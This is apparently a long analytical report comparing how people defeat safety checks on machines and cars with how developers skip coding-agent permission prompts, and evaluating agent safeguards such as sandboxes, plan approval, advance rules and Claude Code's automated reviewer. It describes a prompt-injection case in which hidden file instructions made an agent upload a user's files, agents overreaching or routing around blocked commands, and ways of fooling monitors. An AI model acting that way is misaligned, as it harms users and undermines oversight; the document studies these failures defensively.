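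The head of the 2006 project said that the great majority of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets European rules, so old equipment wasn't to blame. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites a lower figure from the same project, 50%, but that still means many machines met the formal requirements without having safeguards that fit the work. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise traces most tampering to flaws in the machine's protective design, which workers experience as harassment.

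### Assessing the incentive in advance

Designers can look for these problems before a machine reaches the factory. ISO 14119, the international standard for devices that stop a machine when its guard opens, includes a method for assessing people's motivation to defeat these devices. The method is in Annex G of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web version of the method, has the assessor list the machine's operating modes and the tasks that workers do inside the protected area. For each task, the assessor records what a worker would gain by defeating the device, such as faster production or a better view. Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster from a maker of safety equipment, shows the scale for these gains, which is none, minor or substantial. If there is an incentive, the designer tries to remove or reduce it, for example by adding an operating mode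 in which a worker can safely set up the machine with the guard open. A further step is to make tampering harder.

The same exercise would work for a coding agent. Skipping one prompt for an unfamiliar command gains little for a developer at the screen but a great deal for one who leaves a job running overnight, because a single unanswered prompt can hold the job up until morning.

There is little evidence on how well such assessments predict tampering. In the 2020 study, five safety practitioners applied a broader tool based on the standard to 18 machines in Quebec and gave the tool an overall satisfaction score of 82%. But they chose machines whose safeguards workers were already bypassing, so the study can't show whether the tool would have given lower scores to machines whose safeguards workers left alone.

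The ISO method also covers only what a worker gains. It leaves out how likely workers think they are to get hurt or caught.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can include both the gain and the risk. Suppose a person circumvents a check when the time saved is worth more to them than the harm and the penalty they expect to bear:

*v* × *t* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *F*

Here *t* is the time saved and *v* is what that time is worth. *p* is the chance that skipping the check leads to a loss, and *L* is the part of the loss the person bears. *q* is the chance of being caught, and *F* is the penalty.

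An invented example shows how the choice between reading a prompt and skipping it can go wrong. A developer's time is worth $60 an hour, and judging a prompt takes ten seconds. One prompt in 100,000 would lead to a loss if nobody read it, and nobody punishes the developer for skipping.

| Per prompt | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by skipping | 10 seconds at $60 an hour | $0.17 |
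| Expected loss to the developer | 1/100,000 × $5,000 | $0.05 |
| Expected loss to other people | 1/100,000 × $50,000 | $0.50 |

In total, skipping the check costs $0.55 and saves $0.17. The developer still comes out $0.12 ahead because other people bear most of the loss, so even a developer who is neither lazy nor misinformed may skip it.

A penalty could close the gap. If an employer detected one skipped prompt in 1,000, a penalty worth about $117 would cancel the 12 cents. But a penalty might lead developers to approve prompts unread instead of disabling them, because an employer can see bypass mode in the settings but can't tell an unread approval from any other.

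The calculation also assumes that reading a prompt always prevents the loss. If reading catches only some dangerous commands, it must catch at least 30% of them ($0.17 out of $0.55) to be worth the ten seconds for everyone together. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands, and at that rate reading the prompt would cost more than it saved. Many of them probably spent much less than ten seconds, so a developer who reads the prompt may do better. Still, a developer who skips a prompt because reading it seldom helps could be right.

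### A limited budget for compliance

The model treats every prompt as a separate decision that takes a fixed amount of effort, but people may not experience prompts that way. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves as well as to the company. They complied up to a point, then complied less. Beautement and colleagues compare this limit to a financial budget, which an organisation should spend where compliance matters most.

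*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the idea, adds that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the measurable burden, and that the perceived burden accumulates over tasks. On this account, the fiftieth prompt of the day feels more burdensome to a developer than the first, even if both take ten seconds. A prompt for a harmless command also uses up some of the patience the developer will need for a dangerous one.

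Anthropic's testers stopped fewer of the planted commands late in a session than early on, which fits the shared-budget account and habituation equally well. An experiment could help tell them apart by giving developers an unrelated security chore and checking whether they then read prompts less carefully. A shared budget predicts that they would, but habituation to prompts doesn't. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest a shared budget, but not to show where the limit lies or whether everyone has one.

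### Interruptions

Developers often say they skip prompts because the prompts interrupt them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that reviewing requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another interviewee read each request and approved it by hand, but found this exhausting. Zhong and colleagues describe users who accept the risk of running without prompts rather than answer hundreds of them in a session.

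The supervision that remains is tiring too. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. And 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Something similar may happen in cars. Some partial automation systems keep running when the driver steers briefly, while others switch off and have to be turned on again. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. In situations that most people would find unnerving, owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free. Mueller, who led the study, suggests that having to reactivate the system repeatedly may make drivers less willing to step in, but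 notes that there could be other reasons. Owners chose their cars, and what they say they would do may not match what they do on the road.

### False alarms

When a warning turns out to be unnecessary, people see less reason to heed the next one. In Mueller and colleagues' study of new Autopilot drivers, about half of the reminders that stopped at the first stage began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The same was true of 67% of the 46 escalated reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands. Drivers who are already doing what the car requires have good reason to find these reminders annoying.

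Some of these reminders were still needed, though. The annotators counted any touch, however loose, as a hand on the wheel, and a driver can rest a hand there while looking at a phone. Even when the car failed to detect a hand, the driver may not have been paying attention.

False alarms also can't explain why drivers spent more time with both hands off the wheel by the fourth week. By then, a much smaller share of first-stage reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so drivers should have had less reason to game the check if false alarms were their main motive. Perhaps the early false alarms taught them that a nudge was enough to satisfy the check, and they kept doing it when the warnings were justified. But correct warnings would have taught them the same thing, so the study doesn't show that removing the false alarms would have prevented the habit.

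Needless approval prompts differ from these reminders, because a prompt means only that no rule allows the command, not that something is wrong. But a developer who sees one harmless command after another will still learn to expect the next to be harmless, and will usually be right.

### Trust

People also relax when the automation works well. In an early analysis of the Volvo study, IIHS reported that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The analysis covered little driving, and without the system drivers have to do all the steering themselves, so a large ratio isn't surprising.

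Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews with Tesla owners offer a better test, because many of the same people used two systems of different quality. Many more described driving hands-free on Autopilot than on Full Self-Driving Beta, which several thought made too many mistakes. Most drivers adjusted to how well the car drove, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their behavior. The roads also differed, since the Beta was meant for city streets, where few people would want to look away.

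In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. 82.2% said they were more likely to grant one when working in a controlled or isolated environment, where less can go wrong.

Personal experience is poor evidence about rare losses, even though it makes sense to trust a system that performs well. Suppose the developer in the example gets 100 prompts a day and skips them all for 250 working days. That saves about 69 hours, and the chance of a year without a loss is 78%. Most developers who did this would conclude that skipping is safe, but they would have learned very little about whether the risk is one in 100,000 or one in a million, and nothing about how bad the loss would be.

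People also don't seem to reweigh the risk for each kind of work. Wu and colleagues had developers rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from writing documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. A developer who weighed the risks and benefits each time should presumably allow much less autonomy in security work than in documentation. Some did, but 39% still gave agents high autonomy in security and compliance, compared with 51% in documentation. Most of the variation came from neither source and includes measurement error, so individual developers may still vary autonomy in their own ways. On average, though, the model probably describes the benefits of a habit better than it describes a decision people make at every prompt.

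### Deadlines and employers

A deadline makes a developer's time more valuable. If time pressure tripled the value of the developer's hour to $180, the ten seconds saved by skipping a prompt would be worth $0.50, ten times the developer's own expected loss. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects how closely developers oversee their agents, and the AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when short of time. Both findings rely on people's own accounts. An experiment that gave some developers a tight deadline and others a loose one would show how large the effect is.

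Employers influence the decision to defeat a check because they set both the deadline and the penalty. In the German survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated, and only 16.9% could say that there had been none. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Respondents in those workplaces were also about twice as likely to know of an accident caused by tampering (36.8% against 17.9%). EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, reports that the link between tolerance and accidents is statistically significant.

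The link is plausible, but the survey probably overstates it. Some respondents answered for one company and others for all the companies they supervised. A person who supervises 20 companies is more likely to have seen both a tolerant manager and an accident, even if they were at different companies. Company size also complicates the comparison, because tolerance and tampering were both more common in small firms. An accident may also reveal that a manager had known about the tampering.

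Lüken and colleagues describe how tolerance could encourage tampering. Tampering lets the operator work faster, and often nothing bad happens to them, so they are rewarded each time and rarely punished. In the model, a manager who tolerates tampering has set the penalty to zero.

Manufacturers can also encourage tampering. In the newer German survey, 21.3% of respondents knew of cases in which a manufacturer's staff had defeated safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Some of these technicians had shown the customer's workers how to do it. A worker who sees this could reasonably conclude that the safeguard doesn't matter much. A developer might draw a similar conclusion about approval prompts when a coding agent's menu includes an option to stop them, though the developer who chooses it is using a documented option rather than breaking a rule.

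Some evidence suggests that the workplace can also make people more careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% of developers said they checked permission requests more carefully at work than on personal projects. They may have had more to lose at work or expected somebody to hold them responsible.

### Does it help to warn people?

Operators in the 2006 study rated the danger from tampering much lower than inspectors did. If people defeat checks because they underestimate the risk, telling them about the risk should help.

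Wu and colleagues' results look discouraging for this idea. Among developers who knew of incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The odds of doing so (those who did divided by those who didn't) were about three times as high among developers who knew of such problems (odds ratio 3.02, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.38). This doesn't mean that they were three times as likely to do it.

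Wu and colleagues don't treat the association as causal, and it could arise in several ways without knowledge making anyone careless. For example, developers who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more incidents and get more prompts. Adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how the researchers recruited them, lowered the odds ratio only to 2.76. But two daily users can still differ greatly in how many prompts they see and how much they delegate.

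The cause could also run the other way. Worrying practices in the survey included agents writing passwords directly into code, and developers who approve actions without looking may be more likely to encounter such problems themselves. Candour could also contribute, if people who readily admit to approving without looking also readily admit to encountering these problems.

Warnings might have helped these developers. If 80% of them would otherwise have approved some actions without close review, hearing about incidents could have lowered the share to 70%, and the survey results would be the same. Researchers could test this by showing an account of a real incident to a random half of a group of developers, then comparing how both halves respond to planted commands.

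The survey suggests that knowing about incidents isn't enough to make people careful. A case study submitted to REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, similarly argues that people must want to follow security advice as well as be able to. Wu and colleagues found that developers who worried more about risks were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent a task. But worry had no significant association with using safeguards in any of 80 comparisons. This may be because developers remove the details once, before the work starts, whereas some safeguards interrupt the work repeatedly.

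Warnings about risk may have another limit. In the model's example, a developer would have to believe that the chance of a loss was one in 30,000 before reading each prompt was worth the time. The true chance is one in 100,000, so an accurate warning about the developer's own risk would not persuade a developer to start reading, and it would give one who had overestimated the risk a reason to stop. A warning about the $50,000 that other people stand to lose could work better, but only with developers who care about those losses nearly as much as their own or expect to be held responsible for them.

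## Which checks on attention are hard to fool?

Warnings about risk may not persuade drivers to supervise, so it matters how hard the check is to fool. In road tests, cameras that track the driver's gaze do better than sensors in the steering wheel. But testers have fooled both, and most ways of making a check harder to fool also make it more annoying or intrusive for attentive drivers.

### AAA's road test

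The most direct comparison comes from a test of four cars on a Californian toll road, described in the American Automobile Association's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022). Two of the cars, a 2021 Cadillac Escalade and a 2021 Subaru Forester, had infrared cameras pointed at the driver. The other two, a 2021 Hyundai Santa Fe and a 2020 Tesla Model 3, monitored attention only through the steering wheel. The Tesla had a cabin camera, but Autopilot didn't use it to monitor the driver.

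Four AAA researchers drove the cars at 63 mph behind a lead car, with a colleague in the passenger seat watching the traffic. They drove in ten-minute segments, by day and again at night. In one segment, the driver let go of the wheel and looked down while still facing forward. In another, the driver turned their head and eyes down towards the centre console. At each alert, the driver looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds, then became inattentive again. In a third segment, the drivers tried to prevent any alerts by moving the wheel, their heads and their eyes. They used no devices and worked out their own approach in each car.

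| Average time between alerts | Camera | Steering wheel only |
|---|---|---|
| Driver inattentive, not trying to avoid alerts | About 7 seconds | About 57 seconds |
| Driver trying to avoid alerts | 2 min 15 s | 5 min 39 s |

When drivers tried to beat the check, the camera's advantage shrank from a factor of about eight to two and a half. But the two times in the bottom row aren't equivalent, because drivers in the camera cars had to keep glancing at the road to hold off the alerts, while a driver in the other two cars could in principle travel about six miles without looking up.

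The wheel-only figure is probably too low, because a segment lasted only ten minutes and some passed with no alert. Practice could raise both figures, and owners have much longer to practice than the test drivers did. In three of the four cars, drivers who were trying to avoid alerts lasted longer at night than by day. Darkness made no notable difference in the other segments, so AAA suspects that the drivers were getting better at avoiding them.

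AAA also reports that drivers in the camera cars were engaged for about five times as much of the time. This adds little to the table, because AAA counted drivers as engaged for exactly five seconds after each alert, so the figure mostly reflects the number of alerts.

According to AAA's press release *Research* (2022), both kinds of system failed to disable the automation even after multiple warnings. But the drivers had responded to every alert, so the test showed only that drivers could receive dozens of alerts in ten minutes and keep the automation on if they responded each time. It didn't test what the cars would do if a driver ignored the alerts.

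The test included only two cars of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of the camera from other differences between makers. The cars are also old now, and Tesla has since started using its cabin camera to monitor drivers.

### What newer tests cover

IIHS began rating these safeguards in 2024. It rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (IIHS, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

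The overall ratings are a weak guide to how easily drivers can fool each system, because they cover more than driver monitoring. Under IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a system that works with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off can lose enough points to be rated poor even if its driver monitoring is perfect. By contrast, General Motors' Super Cruise met every requirement for reminders, emergency procedures and safety features but was rated only marginal overall. The scoring rules imply that its driver monitoring rated no better than marginal.

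IIHS engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, filled the driver's hands with a foam block the size of a phone, and hung a weight on the steering wheel. None of the 14 systems passed every test. Ford's reacted at once to a covered camera or face but did not detect that the driver's hands were full. BMW's missed the covered camera and face but detected when the driver let go of the wheel. IIHS ran its tests in daylight and did not allow sunglasses when testing systems that tracked the eyes, so a camera could do worse in ordinary use.

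Some of these results are dated. The two Tesla systems, for instance, ran software from before a December 2023 recall. The 2026–27 Tesla Model Y has since won an IIHS award (*Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026), but the criteria cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, not attention checks.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has more recent and stricter criteria. Auto Express reports that alerts for drowsiness and distraction were worth two points under the old scheme, whereas driver monitoring is worth 25 from 2026. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) specifies what a monitor must detect, and its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) adds rules for cars with partial automation.

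| Situation | IIHS, 2024 | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert within 10 seconds for the top mark | Alert after 3–4 seconds, or slightly later with automation on |
| Repeated short looks away | No test | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds, or an equivalent |
| Camera covered while driving | Alert within 10 seconds | Automation off within 10 seconds |
| Fooling a torque sensor | Alert within 15 seconds despite a weight on the wheel | No hand-monitoring points for cars that rely on torque alone |
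| Lockout | After the car has begun an emergency slowdown | Bonus for a lockout after three distractions in 30 minutes |

Euro NCAP's rule on repeated looks addresses a weakness that the NTSB found in Ford's BlueCruise, where even a very brief glance at the road restarted the count of time spent looking away. Under the rule, a glance counts as a return to the road only if it is long enough for the driver to take in the situation, but carmakers propose their own figure for that length.

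Carmakers can also learn to pass a fixed test, much as drivers learn the timing of a fixed reminder. Euro NCAP's laboratories therefore check a random selection of the directions in which a maker claims its monitor can detect a driver looking away. According to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver also wears a randomly chosen accessory that may obstruct the camera's view. Much of the evidence still comes from the maker's own dossier. The protocols show what earns points, not how many cars on the road meet the criteria.

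### Watching the eyes as well as the hands

A gaze monitor can catch a driver who keeps a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. This kind of distraction was common among the heaviest users of Pilot Assist in Reagan and colleagues' Volvo study.

BMW told the Associated Press that its tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the driver-monitoring camera in a system that requires hands on the wheel (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). BMW might be right about drivers who hold the wheel and watch the road anyway, but a wheel sensor alone seems unlikely to detect the Volvo drivers' distraction.

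Gaze monitoring can miss a driver looking at a phone that is nearly in line with the road, as the NTSB found with BlueCruise after the Philadelphia crash. Euro NCAP now tests with phones held in several places near the driver's forward view, but excludes the area straight ahead.

The camera can also penalise attentive drivers. Euro NCAP requires monitors to work for all skin tones and through face masks, long beards and lightly tinted glasses, but not through very dark sunglasses. If the monitor stops working, the car must tell the driver and then switch off the automation within ten seconds, so a driver in dark glasses could lose it while watching the road. The monitor also doesn't have to work for drivers whose eyelids open less than 6 mm.

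Privacy is another concern, because the driver has to accept a camera pointed at their face for the whole trip. Software can analyse the images in the car and discard them, which protects the driver's privacy but leaves investigators with less to examine after a crash.

### Combining signals

A car can require the driver to satisfy both a gaze monitor and a hand sensor, so that neither a weight on the wheel nor a fake face is enough on its own. But a driver can still defeat both sensors, for example by resting a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone held up in line with the road.

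Combining signals also affects false alarms. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly flags an attentive driver in 2% of minutes, and these errors are unrelated. If the car warns whenever either sensor detects a problem, the driver gets a false alarm in about 4% of minutes. If it warns only when both do, false alarms almost disappear, but a driver trying to cheat needs to fool only one sensor.

Accepting more kinds of signal makes a check easier to fool if any one of them is enough to pass it. In Mueller and colleagues' study, Autopilot treated the use of certain steering-wheel controls as evidence of hands on the wheel, and drivers cleared 14% of the reminders that way. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Safety Defeat Device Only Works On U.S. Market Teslas* describes devices that imitate this kind of input electronically. Owners outside the United States and Canada have posted that their cars don't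 accept it. If they are right, Tesla could fix this by changing which inputs the software accepts, without adding a sensor. Some drivers who now clear reminders with those controls would then have to move the wheel, even if they were supervising properly.

### Checking that the face is real

One of the plastic heads on sale in China could fool a camera that checks only for a face pointed at the road. Software could try to detect such heads by checking for blinking, small movements or depth. Blinking alone wouldn't be enough, since a screen can show a blinking face. An infrared camera should be harder to fool with a screen, because ordinary screens give off little infrared light. The software could also check whether the head sways when the car turns and whether the eyes move to the mirrors before a lane change.

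IIHS hides the driver's face in one test, but never uses a fake face. Euro NCAP's listed conditions, such as beards and hats, also involve a real driver in front of the camera. A car could therefore do well in both programmes even if its monitoring system mistakes a plastic head for a driver.

Confirming that a face is live doesn't rule out daydreaming. The extra analysis would also make the monitoring more intrusive and could wrongly reject drivers who blink rarely or have limited facial movement.

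### Demanding a fresh response

Railways found a similar weakness in a much simpler check, the dead man's pedal, which is supposed to stop a train if the driver collapses. The brakes come on when the driver's foot no longer holds the pedal in position. In January 2003, a train entered a bend near Waterfall, south of Sydney, far too fast and derailed, killing the driver and six passengers. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had probably had a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in place. There was also evidence that some drivers wedged the pedal on purpose.

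The pedal could detect a weight but not whether the driver was conscious. The inquiry also wanted trains to have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver responds at intervals. Neither an unconscious driver nor a wedge can respond. But a driver can respond out of habit, and the task interrupts drivers who are already alert.

Autopilot's reminders to turn the wheel work in a similar way, and the drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study learned when to expect them. Varying the interval should make it harder to plan an activity around the next reminder. Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting the timing to each driver's behaviour and making reminders start sooner and escalate faster, though they haven't tested this.

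AAA's results suggest that irregular timing does little by itself. When drivers were inattentive, the Tesla alerted them after 37 to 39 seconds every time, while the Hyundai took anywhere from under 20 seconds to about two minutes. In both cars, drivers who tried to avoid alerts averaged well over five minutes between alerts. They could move the wheel before an alert was due without knowing exactly when that was. Unpredictable timing would probably help more if the longest interval were short and the response required looking at the road, but shorter intervals would also interrupt attentive drivers more often.

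### Slowing down and locking out

Some drivers ignore warnings that have no consequence. If the driver doesn't respond, IIHS wants the car to begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Lexus's Teammate began to slow after 16 seconds in the tests. Only General Motors' system met all three requirements, and three of the 14 systems took no emergency action.

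Slowing the car makes warnings hard to ignore and reduces the speed of a crash if the driver has passed out. But the danger of stopping in a traffic lane would be hard to justify if the monitor were wrong.

A lockout stops a driver from switching the automation back on. In Mueller and colleagues' study, drivers tried to switch it back on after five of the 16 lockouts, twice within about two seconds. They may have been determined to carry on or may not have understood the message. Because lockouts became rarer over the month, Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowdowns and lockouts deter serious misuse. That is plausible, but one driver accounted for most of the lockouts, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Drivers may also have learned mainly to respond before the lockout came.

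Drivers who always respond in time never trigger this kind of lockout. AAA recommends disabling the automation after too many initial alerts, even if the driver responded to each one, and Euro NCAP similarly gives bonus points for a lockout after three distractions. But Euro NCAP caps the score for detecting distraction at 20 points, so a carmaker whose monitor already reaches the cap gains no points by adding a lockout.

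Locking drivers out after a set number of alerts is fair only if most of the alerts are justified. At the average rate of reminders in Mueller and colleagues' study, a limit of three would have locked out a driver travelling at 60 mph in about ten minutes. Many of those reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Euro NCAP's rule counts visual distraction instead, which a good camera should detect more accurately, but even a modest rate of false alarms would lock out careful drivers on long trips.

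### How much will drivers put up with?

A strict check can provoke a political backlash, as the seat-belt interlock did in the United States. Under federal rules, most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. This was much harder to ignore than a warning light, and belt use rose. But a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could also stop a car from starting, and many owners had the interlock disconnected. Later in 1974, Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks, or even the milder measure of a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

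An attention check should anger drivers less than the seat-belt interlock, because a driver who fails it loses only a convenience and can still drive the car manually, rather than being stranded in a car park. But a belt needs fastening only once per trip, whereas an attention check can wrongly flag a driver as inattentive at any moment.

Euro NCAP takes this problem into account. Its test drivers record irrelevant warnings on public roads, and it can withhold points for monitoring that drivers would find seriously unacceptable. Drivers can switch the monitor off when driving manually, though not with one quick button press. It must come back on whenever they turn on the automation. This seems a sensible compromise, because people who dislike the monitor can avoid it by giving up the automation and so have less reason to defeat it.

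### Eyes, hands and thoughts

A good monitor can confirm that a driver's eyes are pointed at the road and that their hands are on the wheel or free to take it. With a check for a live face, it could also confirm that the eyes belong to a person. This is useful because a driver looking at a phone is unlikely to see a stopped truck ahead.

But drivers can look at the road without thinking about it. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a car has to infer engagement from behaviour. A gaze monitor also doesn't give drivers more to do, and AAA suggests that having too little to do impairs their performance. It cites an experiment in which people reacted more slowly when using partial automation than when driving manually.

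Shared steering, in which the system keeps helping when the driver steers within the lane, might help keep drivers attentive. IIHS and Euro NCAP both reward it, and IIHS argues that physical involvement can help prevent the mind from wandering. But shared steering doesn't let the car verify that the driver is thinking about the road. To find out whether a monitor keeps drivers ready to act, researchers would have to measure how quickly drivers respond to a real hazard, not just where they were looking beforehand.

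## Which checks on an agent's actions hold up?

A car's attention monitor must detect whether the driver is supervising, because the driver is the main safeguard if the automation fails. Makers of coding agents have more options. They can limit what the agent is able to do, ask the user about fewer and larger decisions, or let something other than the user approve each action. The table compares five designs.

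| Design | What it asks of the user | If the user stops cooperating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Setting it up, and judging requests to go outside it | The limits hold until the user approves an exception or turns the sandbox off | 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code |
| Approval of whole plans | Reading one proposal per task | An unread plan goes ahead | Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but the catch rate is unknown |
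| Rules written in advance | Foreseeing what to allow and what to block | Rules that block keep working, but rules that ask produce prompts the user can approve unread | In Yan's study, people mostly chose "ask" |
| Automated review | Very little | Review continues unless the user changes mode | Missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions |
| Administrator limits | Requesting exceptions | The limits still hold | Reports of incidents, but no rates |

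Nobody seems to have published both how much harm any of these designs prevents in ordinary use and how often people turn it off.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, which sets two limits. The agent's shell commands can change files only in the project's folder, and they can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys without the network limit, and could break out of the sandbox and reach the network without the file limit. The operating system applies the limits to every program that a command starts, so they still work when a harmless-looking command runs a harmful script.

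Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevents. Users might judge each prompt more carefully when they see fewer of them, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session, so most of a sandbox's protection probably comes from its limits on what the agent can do.

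Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The file editor and any outside tools the user has connected run directly on the machine, according to Anthropic's documentation. Running the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) isolates them too.

Connections that the sandbox has to permit are harder to deal with. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's files to a stranger's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork can't run without reaching that service, so the network limit let the upload through. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests tied to the user's own session.

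A sandbox can also annoy people enough that they abandon it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of OpenAI's Codex respond when the sandbox's limits interfere with their work. Some switch to a mode with no limits, some write very broad allow rules, and some approve requests they don't understand. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins by calling Python.

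### Plans and advance rules

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what it will do. In most sessions, it can't edit the project's code until the user approves. The user therefore decides while already thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues recommend using that moment to settle anything unclear in the request. They cite a study in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%, though that figure doesn't measure whether the agents avoided harm.

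Approving a plan also sets how closely anyone will check the work that follows. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first option on the usual menu approves the plan and starts auto mode, while another lets the user review each edit. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, the first option turns off further prompts instead. A user who picks that option without reading the plan gives up the check on the plan and most checks on the commands.

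Among rules written in advance, a deny rule holds up better than an ask rule because it keeps working when the user stops paying attention, even in bypass mode. An ask rule depends on the user's judgement each time. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is also weaker than a deny rule. The automated reviewer treats the instruction as a reason to block, but can lose it when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

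Rules that cover the right actions are hard to write, because an agent can often get around a blocked command by using another. Software that writes or interprets rules for the user also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a system that generated only about 71% of the necessary rules, and Yan found that a model sorting tools into categories let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

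### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a second model. It first sets aside the user's broad allow rules, such as those for interpreters, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for a single test command. It then sorts each action into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actions that match a remaining rule, and most that only read | The rule decides, and reading usually goes ahead |
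| 2 | Edits to files in the project's folder | They go ahead without review, except for protected files |
| 3 | Most others, including shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | The reviewer decides |

Edits in the project skip review partly because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons through it before deciding. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of real overreach that the reviewer missed from 6.6% to 17%.

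Accepting more misses makes sense if people switch off a check that interrupts them too often. On these figures, the first stage alone would catch about 93% of overreaching actions, and the two stages together 83%. But if the first stage's extra false alarms led more than one user in nine to turn review off, and those users caught nothing themselves, it would stop less overreach in total than the two stages together. Because users bypass tools that are slow or noisy, OpenAI made a similar choice when it trained a model to review code, accepting that the model would find fewer faults.

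Claude Code gives the reviewer the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's requested actions, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent. The reviewer therefore lacks some useful context. For example, if an agent asks to cancel a numbered job that the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

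When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. The March version ended an unattended run at that point, but the current version blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also blocks an action if the reviewer returns no verdict.

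This brings the user back perhaps hours after they last looked at the session. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so most of these prompts are probably false alarms. A user who has learned this may approve quickly, even though an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful would trigger the same prompt.

### How often does auto mode get it wrong?

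Anthropic has published results from several samples. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions, March | 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real overreach, March | 52 actions from employees' sessions | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 actions | Missed 5.7% |
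| Red-team attacks, published in August | Attacks added to records of coding sessions | Misses fell from 12% to 7% |
| Flagged sessions, May–June | Real sessions from users who share data | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval |
| Ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues | 253 actions from 128 tasks | Missed about 81% |

The 0.4% false-alarm rate shows that auto mode seldom blocked harmless actions for Anthropic's own staff. The reviewer may know less about other companies' systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone could explain that figure, because at a rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

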